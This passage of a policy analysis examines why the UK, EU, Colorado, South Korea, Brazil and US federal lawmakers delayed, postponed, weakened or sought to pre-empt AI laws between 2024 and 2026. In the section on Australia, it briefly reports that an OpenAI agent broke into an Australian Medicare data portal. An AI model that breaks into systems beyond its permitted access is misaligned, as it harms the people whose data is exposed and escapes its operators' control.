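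By June the reason given for the delay had changed. The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a wider bill that would also deal with copyright and would take at least another year. The House of Lords had just spent months fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work, so this second delay seems to have had mostly domestic causes.

In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a legally non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. It commits them to promoting "pro-innovation" AI policy and to closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside it.

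The deal gave ministers more to lose by passing a British AI law that Washington disliked, although it does not forbid such a law. By December 2025, American officials had suspended the deal, reportedly because of disputes over issues such as British food standards and the tax on digital services. AI rules were not the reported reason, but the suspension showed that Washington would use technology cooperation to press Britain on other policies.

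### Three explanations in ten weeks

Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, and pressure for a law grew that autumn. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing legal landscape "patchy and confused" and asked for immediate action. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

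At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made training a frontier language model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but probably hasn't committed a crime.

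A larger gap in Narayan's argument is that it concerns models that someone might train in Britain, while people in Britain mostly use models from abroad. Neither of his reasons had anything to do with other countries' timetables.

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the House of Commons committees, that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hoped the G20 group of large economies would agree these principles at its November 2027 summit as a "Manchester Compact", and he set no timetable for a British bill. If ministers wait for the summit and the bill then takes the usual year or so, its duties are unlikely to apply before late 2028.

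Burnham's own evidence that afternoon suggested that such a delay could be harmful. According to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. He also said that victims had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He did accept that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

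The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December, warning about losing access to the newest models and saying that a law could be counterproductive.

In about ten weeks, British ministers went from calling a bill unnecessary to calling it premature and then harmful. These reasons are compatible, but the decision stayed the same while they changed, so none of them is strong evidence of what caused it. None of the three ministers said that Britain was waiting to see how the EU's or California's law worked, so a wish to learn from those laws is the least well supported explanation.

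### Reynolds's argument and the replies to it

Reynolds's argument starts from where AI models are developed. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reported that American companies develop the most advanced models first and Chinese companies follow after a lag. His critics accept this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which asked for an AI Safety Bill in November, also wrote that the firms behind most of the leading models are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

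Reynolds infers from this that a British law can't do much about the risks. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said it is "not as easy" as passing a law so that they go away. This is a good objection to a law meant to slow AI development, because Parliament can't stop a company from training a model in California. It is a weaker objection to a law about what companies offer in Britain. In Constantin's summary, Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as the EU does for its own market.

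Reynolds supposes that companies might withhold their models if Britain legally required independent testing before release. The best available figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, as cited by Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of new regulation. The Centre found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

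These figures give Reynolds only limited support. Britain had no AI law, so its 7% must have other causes, such as data protection rules or companies' habit of launching at home first. The EU, which has the AI Act, lost or waited for only four more releases in every hundred than Britain, and some of that difference may come from its other laws. But companies may be less willing to put up with strict rules in Britain than in the EU, which has more than six times the population. A few delays could also matter a great deal if they affected the best models.

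The argument also holds only if no other jurisdiction has such a law. Reynolds said that this was not something any one country could pass a law for. But the EU and three American states have already passed laws on frontier models, and the leading developers still operate in all of them. The committee found that British law lacks compulsory incident reporting and protects whistleblowers weakly. California already requires both incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A developer that has set up these procedures for California could extend them to Britain at little cost, so fear of acting alone is a poor reason for Britain to wait on these two points.

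Britain has a better reason to wait for others when the measure is compulsory testing before release, or a power to halt a model's deployment. California has neither. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, but signing it is voluntary. A British law requiring independent testing of every frontier model would therefore impose a new requirement on companies.

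Reynolds's remaining premise is that losing access would do more harm than the law would do good. Britain needs advanced models to defend itself against attackers who have them. Smith gives the example of a vulnerability that someone discovered in October with OpenAI's tools. It was in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. That access is valuable. For example, the institute found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours.

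The committee draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. Because the institute relies on companies' goodwill, it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, and nobody has to act when its safety assessment differs from the company's. Byrne made a related point to Burnham at the Liaison Committee. According to the transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A legal power would help only with companies that want to sell in Britain, so the disagreement depends on how likely companies are to leave.

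Burnham's evidence gives some reason to think the companies would stay. He said people at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. They may have meant global rules, though, and a company can sincerely want those while resisting a rule that Britain adopts alone and its competitors elsewhere don't face.

Not all officials share Reynolds's view of testing. The day before his interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before commercial release. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she wanted this access to become an established requirement and compared it to safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

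The committee also disputes the order of events that Burnham proposed, and wants Britain to pursue domestic law and international agreement together. It lists international cooperation as one of five approaches that may all be necessary, alongside measures such as a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. On the day it published its report, it also asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention in 2027. It adds that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, so delay harms the economy as well as safety. Compared with Reynolds in the invented example, the committee sees a greater disadvantage in waiting a year and a smaller one in acting alone.

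Neither side has quantified these costs. Reynolds's argument is strongest against a testing duty that only Britain would impose, but it does not justify delaying duties that companies already meet elsewhere.

### Taking powers while waiting

The government has meanwhile sought some powers over AI developers without a dedicated bill. In October it added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith, would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models. Ministers could sanction companies that refused. The clause applies to companies anywhere in the world. If an electricity company used a foreign AI model, for example, the model's developer could be covered as a critical supplier.

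Smith objects that the government tabled the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little chance to examine it. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promises to pass the bill and presents it as protection for essential services. Burnham conceded that the bill does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

These powers make waiting less risky, because a government that already has them can issue regulations once other countries act instead of starting a new bill. They are also hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument, because a company that would withhold a model over a testing duty in an AI bill has the same reason to withhold it over the same duty imposed through a cyber security law. The government may be relying on the law's narrower purpose to make the duty more acceptable, or it may expect never to impose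 the duty.

### Australia and Canada

Australia and Canada also considered AI laws and don't have one, but other countries' calendars had little to do with it.

In September 2024, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", such as testing and human oversight, for AI in high-risk settings. One of its options was a single AI act for the whole economy. The proposal cited the EU and Canada as examples to follow. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had identified gaps in existing law. The government's National AI Plan dropped the guardrails that December. Under the plan, Australia would rely on its existing laws, which apply regardless of the technology used, and would set up an AI safety institute.

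The Productivity Commission recommended waiting for the results of a domestic review, rather than for other governments to act. The plan's main stated reasons were the strength of existing law and the economic benefits of AI. Australia's lack of a dedicated AI law therefore looks more like plain inaction than strategic waiting. Its position may be changing, also for domestic reasons. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and by November the government was planning a tougher approach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

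Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed because the parliamentary session ended, not because the government chose to abandon it. Ministers had introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, a larger package on privacy. The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the session, causing every unfinished government bill to lapse.

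The decision not to bring it straight back is a different matter. In June 2025 the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on AI's economic benefits. He also said that the United States and China did not want to accept constraints, so Canada would have to build its regulation in steps. That is close to Reynolds's reasoning eighteen months later. Solomon was responding to what the two largest AI powers were willing to do, and he named no foreign law or date that Canada was waiting for.

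## Postponing: what happens elsewhere when a passed law is delayed

A government can also hold back after passing a law, by changing it before companies have to comply. *Postponing* a duty delays the date it starts to apply without changing its content. *Weakening* a duty changes what it requires, whom it covers or how large the fines are. *Repealing* a duty removes it. Authorities can also announce a *grace period*, during which a duty applies but they generally don't punish violations.

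When a government postpones a legal duty, drafters abroad can copy its text as easily as before, but governments that want to learn how the duty works in practice have to wait longer because no company is obeying it yet. A *knock-on effect* occurs when one government's delay leads another to postpone, weaken or repeal its own rules. The EU's postponement of part of the AI Act is the obvious place to look for one.

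### How the EU moved its dates

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems built into products. In July 2025, Airbus, the French AI developer Mistral and other companies asked the Commission for a two-year delay, according to *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, was also lobbying for a delay, but the Commission refused.

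Four months later, the European Commission changed its position. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have tied the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards or other help with compliance. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the duties would have applied to stand-alone systems six months after the Commission confirmed that this help was available, and to systems in products twelve months after. If the Commission never confirmed it, the duties would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. For example, confirmation on 1 January 2027 would have meant that the duties for hiring software applied from that July.

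Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, as CCIA did, and made the Commission's latest possible dates the actual ones. They had settled this before their negotiators met on 28 April 2026, but the talks still failed after 12 hours. Bracy (2026) explains in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that the dispute was over AI in products such as toys and medical devices, which have their own safety laws. Parliament wanted to regulate AI in those products mainly through those laws, and the Council refused. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had backed lighter rules for industrial AI, and the German manufacturer Siemens wanted an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator for Parliament, objected that a complete shift to product safety laws would split the Act into twelve separate compliance systems.

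The failure was risky because, without a new law by the August deadline, the high-risk duties would have started before the standards existed. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE had warned about this in February. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), it asked legislators to deal with the dates first and debate the Act's content afterwards, without the time pressure.

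Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that covered both. It moved one of the twelve product laws, the one on machinery. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The AI Omnibus was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It met that deadline partly because legislators had separated it from the rest of the Commission's digital package. According to White & Case, the proposed changes to data protection law were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

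### What the Omnibus changed

The AI Omnibus is usually described as a delay, but it also weakened some duties and added new ones.

| Part of the AI Act | Before | After | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Matching requirements in machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | Moved to another law |
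| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Postponed by four months for those systems |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it | Weakened |
| Sexual images without consent; child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Added |
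| General-purpose models | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | The same | None |

The postponement also has a permanent effect on which systems must meet the high-risk duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties don't cover a system that was on the market before the application date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sells one unit of a hiring system in November 2027 can go on selling identical units for years without meeting the duties. Every design that reaches the market during the extra 16 months can therefore be exempt. Many systems will probably lose the exemption because software changes often, but companies now have a reason to avoid significant design changes. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

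Legislators also rejected some of the Commission's proposed cuts. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems used in sensitive areas that the companies themselves had judged not to be high-risk. The EU's data protection authorities and civil society groups objected, and the final text keeps the registration requirement but shortens the form. Reopening the Act to delay it also let legislators add the bans on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed. The bans cover tools made to produce such images, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

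The duties on developers of general-purpose models kept their dates, as did the existing bans and most of the transparency rules, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026). The Commission's AI Office gained power over these developers. It now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect premises and impose fines.

### Late standards, worried industry or American pressure?

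The Commission attributed the delay mainly to technical standards and national authorities that were not yet in place. The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and security, but leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write. The law presumes that a company following such a standard complies with the duties it covers. The Commission had asked for these standards by April 2025, but they weren't ready. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the rules, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Without these authorities, nobody could approve the independent bodies that check some high-risk systems before sale. The final regulation gives the same reasons for the new dates.

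A second motive, stated at the start of the Commission's proposal, was to make European companies more competitive by cutting the burden of regulation. A report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, made that case in September 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election. The Commission has proposed ten packages of such cuts since February 2025, in areas including farming, chemicals and cars, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the negotiators reached their deal, Marilena Raouna, speaking for the Council's presidency, said it would strengthen competitiveness and digital sovereignty (CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*).

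Officials expected modest savings from the new dates. Niestadt reports a Commission estimate of €68 million to €204 million, out of up to €429.5 million a year for all the proposed changes to the Act. More than half of that maximum was to come from ending companies' duty to train staff, but the final law only softened that duty. DIGITALEUROPE's director general spoke of avoiding up to €31 billion in costs, but she was calling for further changes, including relief from overlapping product laws, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

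American pressure is harder to assess, because most of the talks were private. The EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July 2025 that left a 50% American tariff on European steel and aluminium. In their joint statement in August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but named no EU digital law, according to PYMNTS's *EU Tech Regs Survive, For Now, in Trade Agreement With US* (2025). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU's digital laws had stayed out of the talks (Brussels Signal, 2025).

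Other evidence suggests that the two sides did discuss the AI Act. Twelve days before the proposal, the Financial Times quoted an unnamed senior EU official who said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible adjustments to the Act. *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump* (Nolan, 2025) relayed the report and the Commission's reply that it remained fully behind the Act. According to TechRepublic's *EU Considers Delaying Key AI Act Rules*, the Commission also confirmed "constant contacts" with Washington but insisted on its right to make its own laws.

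The most explicit American offer came on 24 November, five days after the proposal, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the EU would get "a cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). In Brussels that day, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the EU's platform laws to Lutnick but also went over the new plan to ease AI and data rules (Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules*). She evidently thought the plan would help relations with Washington, though that doesn't mean the Commission wrote it for that purpose.

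Late standards could explain why the AI Omnibus postponed the duties that depend on them. The Commission's original plan, which was to start those duties once the standards were ready, fits that explanation even better. But late standards can't explain why the EU also softened the duty to train staff or gave mid-sized companies the concessions that small ones already had. Competitiveness explains those changes, and the dispute in April was largely about the interests of European manufacturers.

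American pressure was probably not decisive, because the EU relaxed neither the rules that Washington complained about most nor those that fall mainly on American companies. Lutnick's demand was aimed at the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's laws on large online platforms, according to an article published by CEPA. The Commission's package left both laws unchanged. The dates also stayed the same for the duties on general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. Lutnick told European officials that the changes did not go far enough to earn tariff relief.

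American pressure may still have made the Commission readier to act. Its change of mind between July and November 2025 doesn't settle the question, because in those months the EU made its trade deal, member states missed their deadline, and the Commission received 513 responses to a call for evidence on simplifying digital rules, any of which could have contributed. Official statements are also weak evidence, since admitting a concession would have invited Washington to demand more. Drafts from before and after a meeting with American officials would be much better evidence. The Commission also published no impact assessment, in which it normally compares alternatives, because it considered the changes technical.

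On the public evidence, late standards best explain the new dates, and worries about competitiveness best explain the weaker duties. The missing standards would have been a problem under any US president.

### Did other governments follow?

Colorado and South Korea also eased the start of their AI laws, but the order of events rules out much of the possible knock-on effect.

| Date | Government | Decision |
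|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Colorado | Postpones its AI Act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Announces a grace period on fines in a draft decree |
| November 2025 | EU | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| May 2026 | Colorado | Replaces its AI Act with a narrower law that starts on 1 January 2027 |
| July 2026 | EU | The postponement becomes law |

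The first two decisions came before the Commission's proposal. Officials in Denver and Seoul could have known that European companies wanted a delay, but the Commission was still publicly holding to its dates.

#### Colorado

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in 2024 despite reservations. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August. According to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* (2026), they instead postponed the law's effective date to 30 June 2026. This first postponement allowed more time for the stalled negotiations.

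Polis convened a working group that autumn to write a replacement. Before the group's proposal reached the legislature, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the 2024 act on constitutional grounds. The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, in line with President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026). Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days later.

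The new law passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to ComplianceHub (2026), a compliance website. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act, was also one of its sponsors. Polis signed the new law on 14 May.

The replacement is much weaker. It removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes, along with the risk management programmes and impact assessments. The remaining rules mostly cover documentation, disclosure and consumer rights, and apply when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan. They apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay them further.

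Reports of the negotiations give mainly local reasons for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) describes several years of bargaining between supporters of consumer protection and people worried about costs for companies with staff or customers in Colorado. Technology companies had warned that the old law would drive business out of the state. Taft's account doesn't mention the EU.

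The federal government's part is better documented, because the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. But the lawsuit can't have caused the first postponement, which came eight months before the court's order, and the working group had already been preparing a narrower law. The order probably weakened the position of anyone who still hoped to keep the 2024 act, since the state could no longer enforce it.

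Colorado's own calendar is enough to explain why its legislature finished its bill in May, within a week of the EU's deal. The session was about to end, and the old act would have taken effect on 30 June, before the next regular session.

#### South Korea

South Korea introduced a grace period instead of postponing its AI Framework Act. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and companies have had to label AI-generated content and meet its other duties since then. But the science ministry will generally not investigate violations or impose fines for at least a year. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the exceptions as deaths, human rights violations and damage to the nation.

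The ministry had planned this since at least September 2025. The opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (Min, 2025) quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min also notes that the ministry declined to use its power to add to the act's list of high-impact uses.

The ministry's stated reasons were domestic. It wanted to reduce the initial burden on companies and give them time to adapt, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry calls its general approach "minimum regulation".

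South Korea kept its application date after the Commission's proposal in November 2025, which is further evidence against a knock-on effect. The proposal had given Korean officials a good excuse to move the date, and they had two months to do so. Keeping it put South Korea ahead of the EU in applying rules to uses such as hiring and lending. A deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, denied that the government was boasting about being first.

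The Korean grace period and the EU's postponement have similar effects on companies in the short run, since companies face no fines under either. But a Korean company that ignores the act is still breaking the law, and the ministry can act against it in a serious case, whereas European companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties until December 2027. The Korean government can also end its grace period without a vote in the legislature, while the EU would need another amending law to bring its dates forward.

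European influence could still appear later. According to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, the ministry planned a task force from February 2026 to consider revisions to the act. If the ministry extended the grace period to December 2027, that would be a reason to reconsider whether Europe had influenced the timing.

#### Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 isn't law, so it has no application date to postpone. A knock-on effect would be a slower vote or a later starting date in the bill. By May 2026, the lower house had still not voted on it, seventeen months after the Senate did. Eleven of those months passed before the Commission proposed its delay, so the bill was initially slow for other reasons.

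Brazil's electoral calendar is an obvious alternative explanation for any delay since then. The country held a general election in October 2026, and the current lower house's term ends on 31 January 2027. A bill from the Senate carries over to the next term, but the special committee handling it does not. If the house hasn't voted before the term ends, its new members will have to set up another committee or choose a different procedure.

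The EU's delay could matter more in that next round, because opponents will be able to argue that Brazil shouldn't impose European-style duties before Europe does. If committee members cited the EU's new dates, or an amendment set Brazil's application date shortly after December 2027, that would be good evidence that the delay had influenced Brazil. A slow vote alone would be very weak evidence.

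### Can a postponed law still be a model?

The CEPA article argues that a "Washington Pull" and Europe's own need for innovation are drawing the EU towards the more permissive American approach and weakening the Brussels effect. On this view, other governments have less reason to follow the EU now that it has doubts about its own rules.

The opposing view is that later legislators copy a law's text, which a postponement doesn't change. American AI bills support this view. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, yet New York took its 72-hour reporting deadline from the bill, and Illinois revived the bill's idea of annual audits. A postponed law should be at least as easy to copy as a vetoed bill.

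*South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen, 2026) describes the Korean law as following the EU and Colorado acts. But the Korean legislature passed the law in December 2024, before the EU or Colorado had delayed theirs, so the Korean case doesn't show whether jurisdictions still imitate an act after it is postponed.

Vietnam is a better test of whether the EU's delay leads other governments to wait. Its legislature passed a law with much of the EU law's structure in December 2025, weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, and the law took effect in March 2026. This is only moderate evidence, because Vietnam had drafted most of the text before the proposal. It does show that a government can know about the EU's proposed delay and still go ahead with similar rules on an earlier date.

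Postponement does more damage to the EU's other kinds of influence. It weakens the de facto Brussels effect for high-risk systems, because companies can put off redesigning their products. It also delays evidence about what the duties cost and whether they prevent discrimination. A country that wants two years of results before it legislates must now wait until the end of 2029. By then it may have found a working example elsewhere, perhaps in South Korea if the ministry there starts to enforce the country's act.

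The missing standards may matter more than the dates. A foreign government can copy the requirement that a system be accurate, but its companies will still need to know how to measure accuracy. If the European standards are good, other countries could adopt them with or without the Act's text. Until the standards are ready, other countries can copy only the EU's general requirements.

The amendments also leave foreign drafters with two versions of the Act. Laws based on the 2024 text won't include the narrower definition of a safety component, which now excludes software that only assists users or improves performance. Legislators who start today can choose either version. If they choose the amended one, they will still be following the EU's model, including its later changes.

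The postponement should make little difference for frontier models, because the EU left developers' duties in place and began enforcing them on time. If future laws on frontier developers borrow more from California than from the EU, the AI Omnibus is unlikely to be the reason.

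## Pre-emption: how the prospect of a national law changes state laws

The US Congress can override a state's law by passing a national law on the same subject, which is called *pre-emption*. Governments without this power over each other can still copy each other's laws or wait for them. Congress had passed no law on frontier models by December 2026, so any effect on the states so far has come from the prospect of one.

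How much a state stands to lose depends on the form of pre-emption. Suppose Congress adopted California's deadline, which gives frontier developers 15 days to report a serious incident. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only if the federal law allowed stricter state rules.

- A *floor* sets a minimum and permits stricter state rules. New York could keep its 72 hours.
- A *ceiling* bars stricter state rules. Developers would have 15 days in New York too.
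- A *moratorium* bars state rules for a period, with or without a national rule to replace them. If Congress passed only a moratorium, developers would have no deadline to meet in either state.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025, a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which became part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Under the text quoted by Hung (2026) in a Georgetown law journal, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung points out that this would have covered all such state laws, not just those that conflicted with a federal one. There was no federal AI law for them to conflict with.

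The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a compromise cut the moratorium to five years before the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. The White House then tried to put the moratorium into a defence bill and failed again, as Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, recounts in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026).

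On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which could not displace state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not executive orders. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can affect states only through powers the president already has. Federal agencies can sometimes pre-empt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress.

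The order therefore works indirectly. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. A state law stays in force unless a judge blocks it or the state changes or repeals it. The order also listed subjects that federal law should leave to the states, including child safety and data centre infrastructure.

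The administration needed a statute to pre-empt state laws, and the order directed White House officials to recommend one. They published a framework in March 2026 as a template for Congress, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would impose duties on frontier developers and bar any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The bar would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The draft would leave in place state laws of general application and state laws on what happens once a model is deployed.

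The draft defines development broadly to include training a model, fine-tuning it and deciding before release whether it meets safety thresholds. This is much of what the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could displace all three. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) instead says the draft would "federalize" these laws. It lists as pre-empted only a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. But the draft's text does not distinguish federalising a law from pre-empting it, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes.

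New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while the draft federal law gives them 15 days. Trahan's office treats the draft as replacing the whole RAISE Act. But the draft says state law still applies after deployment, which would cover an incident involving a model already on sale. A developer could not be sure which deadline applied until a court decided.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size, independent verification for the largest developers, and a compute threshold of 10^26 operations that officials could adjust. Under the bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports.

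| Date | Measure | What it would do to state law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Bar enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years, later five | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge laws in court; threaten broadband money | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework | None by itself; a template for Congress | Published |
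| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Bar laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Set national rules for frontier developers | Referred to two House committees |

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites an Associated Press count showing that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The FRONTIER Act lapses when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

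A moratorium on state laws without national rules failed even under Republican control, and now has very little chance. Democrats can also decide which bills reach a vote, and could set national minimum standards that let states keep stronger laws. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) predicts a bill in early 2027 with tougher safety standards than the FRONTIER Act and narrower pre-emption. Trahan is already rewriting her bill to let the government order a developer to correct a problem or pause a model. She now calls transparency rules "table stakes", though they once seemed the most Congress would accept.

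Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto any bill. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might finish with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on that projection, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them.

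*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto favours light rules. Hashim thinks the defeat could push Trump to sign something stronger. In either case, pre-emption is an obvious concession for Democrats to offer in return for Trump's signature, because he has said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted by Jung, 2026, of the Washington Legal Foundation). The executive order doesn't depend on Congress, so a state that passes an AI law in 2027 still risks a federal lawsuit.

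### Do states hold back or hurry?

A state legislator who expects pre-emption might hold back, because passing a law takes time and political favours that may be wasted if Congress soon cancels it. The order adds the risk of losing money. But the legislator might instead hurry, to get rules working before pre-emption takes effect and make it harder for Congress to remove them.

Governments gain most from rushing to pass laws when early laws survive pre-emption, as happened with the smoking rules that North Carolina towns hurried to pass. The federal AI texts did not protect early laws. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws they already had, and under the June draft, no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law on model development.

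#### The number of laws

Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws enacted by states between January and 1 July 2026, down from 121 in the same months of 2025. The number of states that enacted at least one fell proportionally more, from 39 to 29, so the average per legislating state rose from 3.1 laws to about 3.8.

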